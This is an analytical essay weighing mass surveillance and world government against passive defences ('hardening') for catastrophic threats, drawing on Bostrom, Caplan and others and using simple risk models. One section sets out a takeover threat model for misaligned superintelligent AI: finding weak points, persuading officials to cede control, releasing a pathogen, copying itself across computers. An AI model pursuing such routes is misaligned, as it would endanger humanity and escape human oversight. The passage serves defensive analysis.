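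He also warns against pushing this argument too far, because such regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously. Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over everything else in the economy. A total surveillance state might therefore stop a known threat quickly but be slow to learn of an unfamiliar one. That would be especially dangerous with Type-0 vulnerabilities, where everyone's safety may depend on a physicist who is willing to say the official calculation is wrong.

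Even a benevolent system could have some of this effect. People often work out unpopular ideas in private before they are ready to defend them, and constant recording would encourage them to stick to conventional ones. Defenders of surveillance reply that people adapt. The British have grown used to street cameras, and someone born into a fully monitored society might not find it strange. But street cameras don't record what people write in their diaries, and some of the harm may appear only when people can no longer go anywhere unobserved.

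### Why a world tyranny could last

Caplan counts more than 100 million civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century. That is about 4 per cent of the people alive in 1950, well short of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. But in Cambodia, which had the highest death rate, about a quarter of the population died in three years. A world government that behaved like the Khmer Rouge would easily exceed Bostrom's threshold.

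The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways such states have ended. Caplan considers war and succession the most important. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good, under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

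Caplan thinks those successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but it will then fall behind its rivals until they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian blocs, like the three in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable.

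Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much protection he expects from rival states.

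Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically. He worries that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

Caplan thinks better surveillance technology would make it easier to root out dissent but would be unlikely to make a regime last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top, so he is more concerned about brain scans that could expose sceptics, genetic screening for obedience, and life extension for dictators than about surveillance.

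He may have underestimated surveillance. The Panopticon would record what every official read, typed and said at home throughout their career. Software that could detect a plot from that record might well detect a loss of faith too.

If Caplan is right, Bostrom's two remedies, intrusive policing and world government, are much more dangerous together than apart. Intrusive policing in many competing countries would be oppressive, but some of them would probably abandon it. Under a world government without such policing, people would still have room to organise against the government. Yet Bostrom thinks stopping the deadliest pathogens would require both.

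### Policing that creates enemies

According to Ćirković, totalitarianism could enlarge the apocalyptic residual (the Ye Wenjie effect) in two ways. Some people embrace the regime's contempt for human life, while others become so disillusioned by the regime that they lose their empathy and end up hating humanity. If stronger policing gradually becomes totalitarian, it will radicalise more people, and their plots will seem to justify still stronger policing.

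Even the novel that gave the effect its name is mixed evidence for it, because Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

Radicalisation could cancel the benefit of surveillance, but how much it would take depends on how well the surveillance works. Suppose surveillance raises the share of plots that the authorities stop from 50 to 90 per cent. The share that gets through falls from 50 to 10 per cent, so the number of plots would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. If the share stopped rises only to 60 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in plots is enough. Radicalisation is therefore a much better argument against surveillance that people resent and that works only moderately well than against a nearly perfect system.

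Ćirković compares his proposed map of dangerous technologies to a car mechanic's mental picture of an engine, which shows the parts likely to fail without describing each one in full. Researchers could build the map by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations. He is hopeful about deradicalising people embittered by tyranny, because their opposition to it suggests they still have moral convictions to appeal to.

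In a note, he concedes that something like the Panopticon could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky. He also thinks totalitarian states might be good at stopping Type-2b threats, because intrusive surveillance would detect such slow processes.

### Freedom as a defence

A more ambitious objection is based on the Enlightenment values of political liberty and technological progress, and on the belief that liberty promotes progress. On this view, people who are free to invent will find an antidote for each dangerous technology, and faster research will shorten the wait for it. For example, if a weapon would otherwise appear ten years before its antidote, making all research ten times as fast would cut the wait to one year.

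But if installing a defence everywhere takes 20 years, the faster research shortens the period of danger only from 30 years to 21. An attacker may need to use the weapon just once, in one place. Faster research would also bring forward any weapon that has no antidote.

Liberal critics are more persuasive about the incentives of a world surveillance state. It could protect people only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to treat political opposition as a threat to human survival. It might suppress harmless inventions that could enrich its rivals, including some antidotes. It would also want dangerous technology of its own, such as the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom imagines it keeping. Having the power to solve a problem would not guarantee that it did so. Many governments know that fossil fuels do harm and could stop subsidising them, but they continue.

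Bostrom's defenders reply that surveillance could be limited to a few kinds of activity and end once an unusually dangerous period has passed. But that depends on a reliable way to take the surveillance powers back, and Bostrom does not provide one.

Other critics question how many people would use a black ball. Terrorists with political demands may be open to negotiation, and the smaller number who want destruction for its own sake may be less capable. Nobody has yet caused such a catastrophe, perhaps because it is harder than it looks, because the people who want it are incompetent, or because existing surveillance works. The last explanation would strengthen the case for having some surveillance.

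### Weighing one catastrophe against another

Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots. They disagree about the size of the two risks, and a simple inequality shows what their disagreement depends on. Surveillance is justified only if

(p₀ − p₁) × C > (t₁ − t₀) × T + E

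Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a catastrophe without and with surveillance, and t₀ and t₁ are the corresponding chances of a world tyranny. C is the loss a catastrophe would cause, T is the loss a tyranny would cause, and E is the everyday harm of being watched even if all goes well. Each loss is the share of life's value that disappears in a year, multiplied by the number of years the loss lasts.

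Suppose, using invented figures, that a century of surveillance would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2 but raise the chance of a world tyranny from 1 per cent to 5. The catastrophe would halve the value of life for 50 years, a loss equal to 25 ordinary years, so cutting its chance by 8 percentage points would save an expected 2 ordinary years. A tyranny would also halve the value of life for as long as it lasted. The table leaves E out.

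| Chance each year that the tyranny ends | Average length | Expected loss from the added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 25 years | 0.5 years' worth | Surveillance saves four times what it costs |
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 2 years' worth | The two are equal |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 years | 20 years' worth | Surveillance costs ten times what it saves |

The probabilities of catastrophe and tyranny are the same in every row. Only the chance of reversing the tyranny changes, and that is enough to make total surveillance a terrible choice instead of a good one. A world government matters so much to the argument because it would remove the foreign rivals that have helped end past tyrannies.

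The everyday harms of surveillance matter more than they seem to. If being watched made each year of the century 1 per cent worse for everybody, E would equal the value of one year, which is half of what surveillance saves. At 2 per cent, E would equal everything surveillance saves, so the system would not be worth having even if it could never become tyrannical.

The result is different if the catastrophe is extinction, which is also permanent. With the same probabilities, surveillance would save an expected 8 per cent of the value of humanity's future. It would also add 4 points to the probability of tyranny. Even if that tyranny lasted for all of that future, halving the value of each year, the expected loss would be only 2 per cent. But Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If every year under it were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the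 expected loss would again equal the expected gain.

The critics' case is therefore strongest when civilization could recover from the catastrophe but not from the tyranny. Civilization could recover from many of the disasters that meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. As a rough test, suppose Caplan's odds measure what unification would cause. Going from the present number of countries to one would then raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points, an expected loss of about 125 years' worth. A world government would have to prevent five catastrophes of the size in the example to make up for that.

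The result also depends on how likely the catastrophe is without surveillance. If that chance were 1 per cent instead of 10, even a perfect system could save only a quarter of a year of ordinary life. That gain would be too small to justify surveillance if it still added 4 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, even if the tyranny lasted only 25 years.

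## Does any threat have no passive defence?

The benefit of surveillance depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without it, and hardening can lower that likelihood. People who say that a threat has "no defence" may mean that nothing could survive the attack, that society could not afford protection, or that protection would work but would not be ready until after the weapon was. A government would have reason to respond differently in each case.

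### Impossible, too expensive or too late

Three questions separate these meanings:

1. Can a target survive the attack at all?
2. What does protection cost compared with attack?
3. Can protection be in place before the attack becomes possible?

If nothing can survive the threat, the limit on passive defence is physical and probably permanent. If protection is possible but too expensive, economic growth or cheaper manufacturing may eventually make it affordable. If protection is just not built yet, the danger ends when it is finished.

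The ratio of defence costs to attack costs can be misleading because it leaves out how much the attackers can spend. Suppose defenders must spend $1,000 to match every dollar spent on attack. If the apocalyptic residual consisted of 8,000 people with $10,000 each, matching their combined $80 million would cost $80 billion, less than a third of what the United States spent on fire protection in 2014. Matching a hostile state with $10 billion to spend would cost $10 trillion. The calculation also assumes that defenders can put protection where the attack will come. With easy nukes, they would have to protect every city at once, so the cost would depend on the number of cities rather than the attackers' budget.

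It is easier to calculate how late a defence would be. If a defence takes 15 years to install and work begins five years before the weapon is discovered, it will be ready ten years after the discovery. If the weapon can be used three years after the discovery, society is exposed for seven years. An earlier start or a slower spread of the weapon would shorten that period.

Whether a passive defence is enough also depends on what has to survive. A bunker may save its occupants while the city above them burns. Hardening can keep losses below Bostrom's threshold for devastation without saving everybody.

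### Nuclear explosions

A single warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Farther from the explosion, a shelter can protect people from fallout and much of the blast. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly its whole population, so a rich country can afford them. But people have to reach the shelter in time. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, while a bomb hidden in a van would explode without warning.

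Dispersal would save more lives, but it would require giving up cities. If Americans lived evenly spread across the 48 contiguous states, each 100 square miles would hold only about 11,000 people. Dispersal would not help if smoke from many burning targets darkened the sky and ruined harvests. People would need stored food to survive that.

Since no affordable construction can save a city, governments have turned to active defence. The United States has spent about $400 billion over more than 65 years on stopping ballistic missiles, mostly intercontinental ones. The American Physical Society found that none of the resulting systems had been shown to be effective against a realistic intercontinental attack. Its study considered only whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched together, and left out the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces.

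The existing American system tries to hit warheads during the 20 to 30 minutes they spend coasting through space. Lightweight decoys follow the same path as the warhead there because there is almost no air to slow them. The operators have 44 interceptors and would fire four or five at each object they could not identify, so about ten objects would use them all up. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, even though the testers scripted the conditions to help it succeed.

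Interceptors could instead strike a missile while its engines were still burning and before it released any decoys. That phase lasts only three to five minutes, and less for a missile with solid fuel. The interceptors would have to wait in orbit, and at any given moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The physicists calculated how many the United States would need:

| Attack | Interceptors that fire almost automatically | Interceptors if commanders have 30 seconds to decide |
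|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Even these numbers would leave Alaska and many northern cities unprotected. The 5,500 interceptors in the table would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile they were meant to stop. One more missile would cost the attacker about $20 million. Defence is therefore 500 to 900 times as expensive as attack, which the American Physical Society rounds up to 1,000. Cheap commercial rockets might cut the cost of the interceptors tenfold or more, but after a tenfold cut defence would still be at least 50 times as expensive. The physicists expect many of the hard problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

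The Trump administration nevertheless wants to build a national missile shield called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). That comes to about $175 a year for each American, more than the $140 a head that Bostrom allowed for his Panopticon. In November a Senate committee slashed the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee warned that relying on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, threatened the programme's success.

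The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects Israel's Iron Dome as evidence for defence against long-range missiles, which are much harder to hit than the short-range rockets Iron Dome engages. Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90 per cent of those rockets. A town can endure the remaining 10 to 20 per cent when they carry ordinary explosives, but the same failure rate against nuclear warheads would destroy one or two cities out of ten.

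Cities have almost no defence, active or passive, against nuclear weapons. But surveillance of ordinary citizens would not stop a government's missiles, and the scarcity of fissile material already keeps individuals from making bombs.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Missile defence seems to work less well as both sides add missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether other kinds of conflict follow the same pattern. Strategists had often expressed the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe treated it as changing with the amount both sides invest.

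If attacker and defender both spend more, the defender might benefit more, because some defences work much better once they are complete. An attacker can march round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France had not extended its Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, and the German army exploited this gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed it.

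The same reasoning applies to software, where an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. Suppose a program has N flaws and each side finds x of them at random. The attacker finds x flaws, and the defender has missed a share (N − x)/N of them, so the attacker can expect x(N − x)/N usable flaws. For a program with ten flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
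|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More effort by both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, because armies leave gaps along a front until they are large enough to fill it.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

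- A fully defended point is safe, as a patched flaw is.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably cannot cover every point, because interceptors packed densely enough to block every path would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its missile, then on average one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

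In a plainer account for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a software defender will eventually find every flaw. Their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The result also requires defenders to make the effort, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* points out that attackers gain an advantage by default wherever companies do not invest in security.

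*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models AI in cybersecurity, describes the advantage moving the other way, from defender to attacker. Attackers can use AI to weaken the defenders' own AI, and the more of it the defenders have installed, the more there is to weaken, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. A shift in advantage from attack to defence is therefore a reasonable guess for some conflicts, but not for all. Much depends on whether the defender faces a limited number of openings and can close them faster than new ones appear.

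### Pandemics and the world outside the barriers

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. Whether their conditions hold for disease depends on what the defenders try to cover. The number of possible pathogens is practically endless, so nobody could prepare a treatment for each one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities (2023)* warns that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model.

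Pathogens have only a few routes into the body. Masks, filtration and germicidal light make the air safer whichever pathogen it carries, and they can end an epidemic without stopping every infection. People can therefore survive an engineered pandemic, and rich countries could easily afford the masks. The main problem is time, because a contagious disease can spread round the world in weeks, while factories need months to make enough equipment for everyone. The equipment has to be made beforehand.

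Barriers don't protect most crops, livestock and wild species, which live outside them. If growing each person's food took 5,000 square feet of sealed greenhouse, building enough for everyone would cost more than three years of world output, even at only $10 a square foot.

Agriculture has cheaper forms of hardening. A disease of one crop usually doesn't infect unrelated ones, so farmers who grow many kinds of plants can still harvest the others. Seed banks preserve varieties that might resist a new disease, and grain stores feed people while farmers replant. But wheat, rice and maize supply over 40 per cent of the calories people eat, the world's grain stocks would last only a few months, and switching to another crop takes at least one growing season. Governments could afford larger grain stores, which would cover much of the shortfall.

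Ecosystems have no equivalent of the masks and filters that can protect people. Zoos and seed banks might save some species, but they could not replace the pollination, clean water and fisheries that wild populations provide.

Mirror bacteria are the hardest biological case, though scientists dispute how dangerous they would be. Some fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. If so, they might infect animals and plants as well as people, and natural predators might not keep their numbers down. Sealed buildings could protect a few people for a while, but that would not be a successful defence if the plants and animals outside were dying. Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria could get enough food from natural molecules to spread, or think that immune systems would still have some ability to fight them, and it would be too dangerous to settle the question by releasing one.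 For now, the restraint that researchers have already shown can protect the world without general surveillance.

### Misaligned superintelligent AI

How well an air filter stops a virus doesn't depend on intent. But a superintelligent AI whose goals conflicted with human goals could study a society's defences and attack wherever they were weakest. Passive defences against such an AI would include secure software, control systems with no internet connection, and power and water supplies that people could run by hand. They would also include clean air and masks, since the AI might use a pathogen.

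Such an AI would need only one weak point. If it had ten independent ways of taking power and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of blocking all ten. Even excellent defences for computer networks and laboratories would not help if the AI could persuade the right officials to hand over control.

People who start wars or epidemics usually have to protect themselves from the consequences, but an AI could release a disease without needing any defence against it, as long as machines could keep its power stations and computers running. While those still depend on human workers, killing the workers would also disable the AI. Robots may eventually replace those workers and remove this protection, so defenders have limited time to prepare.

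A well-behaved AI could help the defenders but would probably have to obey the law, while a hostile one could steal money and copy itself onto any computer it could get into. On the other hand, the defenders' AI could openly use the resources of companies and governments, which a fugitive AI could not.

As in the dispute over *AI 2027*, the outcome depends mostly on how far ahead the hostile AI is. If it were only slightly better than its opponents, secure systems and spare capacity might delay it long enough for people to shut it down. If it were vastly better, it might find ways to attack that no human had thought of, and nobody can estimate the cost of a defence without knowing what it has to stop. That uncertainty is a good reason to prevent such a system from being built, but a poor reason to put cameras on everyone, because filming most people would not show what was happening inside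 a data centre.

### High-speed impacts and physics accidents

A future civilization with very fast spacecraft could use them as weapons. A spacecraft's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and more steeply near the speed of light. One tonne moving at a tenth of light speed carries as much energy as about 108 megatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear test. Accelerating it to that speed would take about a day and a half of the world's electricity, even with no energy wasted, so nobody can do this yet.

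Warning time falls quickly as an object's speed increases. Light from a launch near Neptune takes just over four hours to reach the Earth. An object travelling at a tenth of light speed would arrive about 37 hours after the light, but one at 99 per cent would arrive only two and a half minutes after it. A planet cannot move out of the way. Deep shelters might save people from the smaller impacts, and a civilization spread over many worlds and moving habitats could survive the loss of one. Such dispersal is far too expensive today, but a civilization rich enough to build the weapon might also be able to afford to disperse.

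Vacuum decay, a kind of physics accident, is the only threat for which no passive defence is even imaginable. Physicists have considered whether empty space could fall into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter in its path. No shelter would survive, and no warning could arrive in time to be useful. By contrast, a self-sufficient colony on another planet might survive an accident that turned the Earth into strange matter.

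Physicists consider both extremely unlikely. One reason is that cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth and the Moon still exist. This argument is persuasive when an experiment closely repeats something that has already happened many times in nature, but weaker when the experiment creates conditions that do not occur naturally.

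The clearest example of a threat with no passive defence is a physics experiment that causes a catastrophe, and it gives little support to mass surveillance. The experiments that have caused concern need enormous machines, which governments fund and thousands of scientists operate openly. The useful precaution is to review those experiments carefully, not to monitor everyone else. The case for surveillance would be stronger only if physicists discovered a catastrophic process that someone could start in a garage, and nobody has found a reason to expect one.

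### Does the balance ever change?

Most future weapons cannot be tested this way because nobody has imagined them yet. Some people take comfort from history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.

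A possible explanation is that nearly every attacker also has to defend something. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore both help and hurt everyone, leaving the balance of power roughly unchanged.

One reply is that people build little where they cannot defend it. During the Second World War, elite teams could read messages that an enemy had carefully encrypted. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break directly. This large shift towards defence made online shops and banks possible. Without it, the internet would probably be much smaller, and losses to hackers might still look modest because there would be less to steal. Losses can therefore stay stable even when the balance between attack and defence changes a lot. Likewise,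 in a world with easy nukes, a historian might find that few cities were destroyed each century because few people lived in cities and there were few to destroy.

Deaths in war are an even less reliable measure. Millions died in the First World War even though trenches and machine guns gave defenders a great advantage. The number of deaths may depend mostly on how many losses a society will accept before it gives up. The long-run trend is flat, but the rate has swung between about one and about 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people, and a return to the average in the following century doesn't help the people who were killed.

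Even if the explanation holds for states, it does not cover the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even if it killed them, because someone willing to die has nothing to defend. The record for biological threats is also short, since small groups have been able to afford sequencing for only a few years.

It may be a mistake to speak of a single offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* notes that the term can refer to spending, the extent of damage, difficulty and several other things. It questions whether asking which side has the advantage is very useful, since the aim is to help defence either way.

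The first essay in The Course Correct's series on misconceptions about the offence-defence balance argues that the balance depends on who the opponents are and what they aim to do. In one example, seizing half of a mountainous country costs an invader three times as much as it costs the inhabitants to prevent it. Seizing the whole country costs the invader no more than it costs the inhabitants to defend it, because they are too few to guard all their territory.

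The Course Correct also describes how a defence could backfire. In its example, a country builds impenetrable border walls to keep out a rival's army. Another neighbour has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, and with it the neighbour's reason not to use the weapon. The essay concludes that people who want to speed up defensive technology should pay more attention to alliances and political institutions.

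This is a serious objection to hardening as a way of keeping peace between states, where either side may strike first, but it is less of a problem for Type-1 threats. The essay accepts that in lone-wolf bioterrorism it makes sense to treat everybody else as the defender. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence.

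### Friendly worlds and magnesium sand

For most of his life, Nielsen implicitly believed the Friendly World Hypothesis, his optimistic counterpart to Bostrom's hypothesis. He therefore thought that governments should restrict obviously harmful products, such as leaded petrol, and leave basic research free. He now doubts that this approach will always be safe.

He thinks the Friendly World Hypothesis is the default position among people who work on advanced technology, though few have argued for it. It made sense when even moderate destruction was very difficult, but the past century has made it less obvious. When he asks people whether recipes for ruin are possible, some feel they are and others feel they aren't. Many prefer not to consider the question, which leaves them with the default.

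Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand to show that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Each grain has a thin coat of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the magnesium alight. It would burn hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen and spreading the fire across the sand. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they understood the chemistry, and after that almost anyone could start the fire.

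Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet may not work as described. Even if it does, the example shows only that such worlds are possible, not how likely Earth is to be one. It is most useful as a reply to people who think a long and peaceful history proves a planet safe.

Those people might say that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened. Nielsen discusses this argument using the example of Ice-9, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any ordinary water it touches. The argument is that if Ice-9 could form easily, it would have formed by chance long ago, and nobody would be here now.

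Nielsen objects that random processes produce very few of the possible arrangements of matter. Even 300 parts that can each take two positions have about 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Water molecules on Earth have had time to form only a tiny fraction of the arrangements possible for them. Someone who understood water well could concentrate on the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random. Nielsen does not think Ice-9 is likely, but he argues that dangerous weapons usually come from better understanding, so their absence from nature is weak evidence that people could not make them.

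This makes history less reassuring about deliberate attacks, but leaves the cosmic-ray argument largely intact. It is also no reason to expect an unknown weapon to have no passive defence. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet, for example, could clear the sand from around their cities once they knew of the danger, if they had time before somebody struck a spark.

With present technology, the limits on hardening against the known threats are roughly as follows:

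| Threat | Best passive defence | What it leaves open | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Shelters, dispersal and stored food | Cities, and people who get no warning | Economic, and physical close to the explosion |
| Engineered pandemics | Masks and clean indoor air | People who lack equipment when the outbreak starts | Mainly time |
| Engineered diseases of crops and wild species | Varied crops, seed banks and food stores | Harvests until farmers can switch crops, and nearly all ecosystems | Time for crops, economic for ecosystems |
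| Mirror bacteria | Sealed buildings and protected food production | Most of the living world, if the warnings are right | Economic, and perhaps physical for ecosystems |
| Misaligned superintelligent AI | Secure software, isolated control systems and manual backups | Any route to power that the defenders have missed | Time, and perhaps physical if the AI is far ahead |
| High-speed impacts in space | Deep shelters and settlements on many worlds | The surface of any planet that is hit | Economic for civilization, physical for the place struck |
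| Physics accidents | Colonies on other planets, if the accident destroys only one | Everything, in the case of vacuum decay | Physical for vacuum decay, economic for accidents that a colony could survive |

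## How reliable would prevention have to be?

Hardening gives only partial protection against nearly every threat in this debate, so prevention has to cover the rest. How reliable prevention must be depends on how many people could attack, how many of them would try, and how often an attempt would work. A simple model relates these quantities for the worst Type-1 threats, in which a single successful attack would devastate civilization.

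### A formula for yearly risk

Let N be the number of people able to attack, q the chance that each of them tries in a given year, s the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody interrupts it, and d the share of attempts that the authorities intercept. The world should then expect N × q × s × (1 − d) successes a year. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is

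Yearly risk = 1 − exp(−N × q × s × (1 − d))

where exp is the exponential function. When the expected number of successes is well below one, the risk is almost equal to it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and that one attempt in ten would destroy civilization. There would be an average of one attempt a year and one success a decade. If no attempts were intercepted, the risk of a success would be about 9.5 per cent a year, and civilization would have an even chance of lasting seven years. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without a formula. He gave the example of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make a biological weapon, and thought civilization would probably fall within a few years.

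A government might aim for a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which comes to about 1 per cent a century. Without any help from hardening, the police would have to intercept 99.9 per cent of attempts. Hardening that lowers s makes their task easier:

| How far hardening cuts an attempt's chance of success | Share of attempts the police must intercept |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 99.9 per cent |
| Tenfold | 99 per cent |
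| A hundredfold | 90 per cent |
| A thousandfold | None |

A hundredfold cut lets the police miss one attempt in ten instead of one in a thousand. The same cut in N or q would help them just as much.

Preventing even 99.9 per cent of attacks may be possible if they take a long time to prepare. A plotter who has to buy equipment, rent premises and recruit a helper gives the police three chances to notice. If they have a 90 per cent chance of noticing each step, independently, only one plotter in a thousand gets past all three. If someone can assemble a weapon in an afternoon from household materials, the police might have one chance or none.

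### When the measures do not multiply

The table rests on the assumption that attackers who escape the police are no better than the rest at defeating the hardening, which may well be wrong. Suppose that one attacker in ten is highly skilled, and that the police catch all the unskilled ones and none of the skilled, so d is 90 per cent. Hardening stops every unskilled attack and nine in ten of the skilled ones, so on average it cuts successful attacks a hundredfold. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. But only skilled attackers reach the targets, and one in ten of them gets through, so the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year.

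Surveillance can also fail everywhere at once. A system that caught every plotter for 51 weeks of the year and broke down for the other week would leave a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, if plotters could strike during that week. The breakdown would matter less if preparations took months, because the police could still find the plotters once the system was working again.

Attempts are also not always independent. Bostrom expects that after someone destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, the idea would occur to people everywhere and q would jump. Copycats would matter a great deal if civilization could survive the first ten successful attacks, but not if the first were fatal.

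### If nothing can lower the chance of success

For a threat that hardening cannot reduce, the risk depends only on the other three quantities. If s stays at one in ten and q at one in a million, the police have to meet a stricter standard as more people become able to attack. If 100 million people could do it, there would be about 100 attempts a year and the police could miss one in 100,000. If all 8.3 billion people could, there would be 8,300 attempts a year and the police could miss only one in 8.3 million. That is about one missed attempt every thousand years, and it is hard to think of any institution that has been so reliable for so long.

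The case for surveillance is therefore weaker than it first appears when everybody can make a catastrophic weapon, because surveillance would probably fail too. The case is stronger when only a limited number of people could attack, because the police might catch enough of them, but then there is also less reason to watch everyone else.

Easy nukes are a partial exception, because each bomb destroys only one city. If 8,300 people tried every year, the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them and all the remaining bombs worked, the world would lose about eight cities a year. That would be horrifying, but the deaths would take a long time to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population.

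### How long civilizations last in Sotos's model

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used an even simpler model to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can misuse biology. If E people or states are able to end civilization, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. He assumes that the weapon never fails and that better defences reduce E, so E × P corresponds to the whole product N × q × s × (1 − d).

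If 10,000 people had the means to end civilization, and each had one chance in ten million of doing so in a given year, half of such civilizations would end within about 700 years. The risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years, which Sotos considers the more useful figure for planning because a new drug or vaccine can take that long to develop. He also imagines a future in which a million hospital staff routinely write custom viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over ten years, each of them would need to have less than one chance in a billion per year of ending civilization. Sotos doubts that human nature allows a figure that low.

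He also suggests that this could explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. The number of surviving civilizations halves with every median lifetime, so only about one in 10²⁴ would remain after 80 median lifetimes, or 56,000 years if the median is 700 years.

The long-run result depends on E and P staying constant. One objection is that no weapon would go thousands of years without a countermeasure. Sotos replies that new attacks could keep replacing old ones. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. This argument works if every attack needs its own remedy, but masks and clean air protect against many pathogens at once.

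He also underestimates how much uncertainty matters. He says that spreading P around an average would only shorten survival, which is true if P varies from person to person but not if nobody knows how dangerous the world is. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero, civilization has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving a century, compared with less than 1 per cent if the risk is known to be 5 per cent. A model of this kind can show that a given risk is intolerable without showing that the world faces it.

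In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalises, how long humanity survives depends heavily on what counts as its end. Cooper assumed ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. But at that rate, ten billion people would make about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so for most of the 8,000 years there would presumably be too few people alive to produce many attackers.

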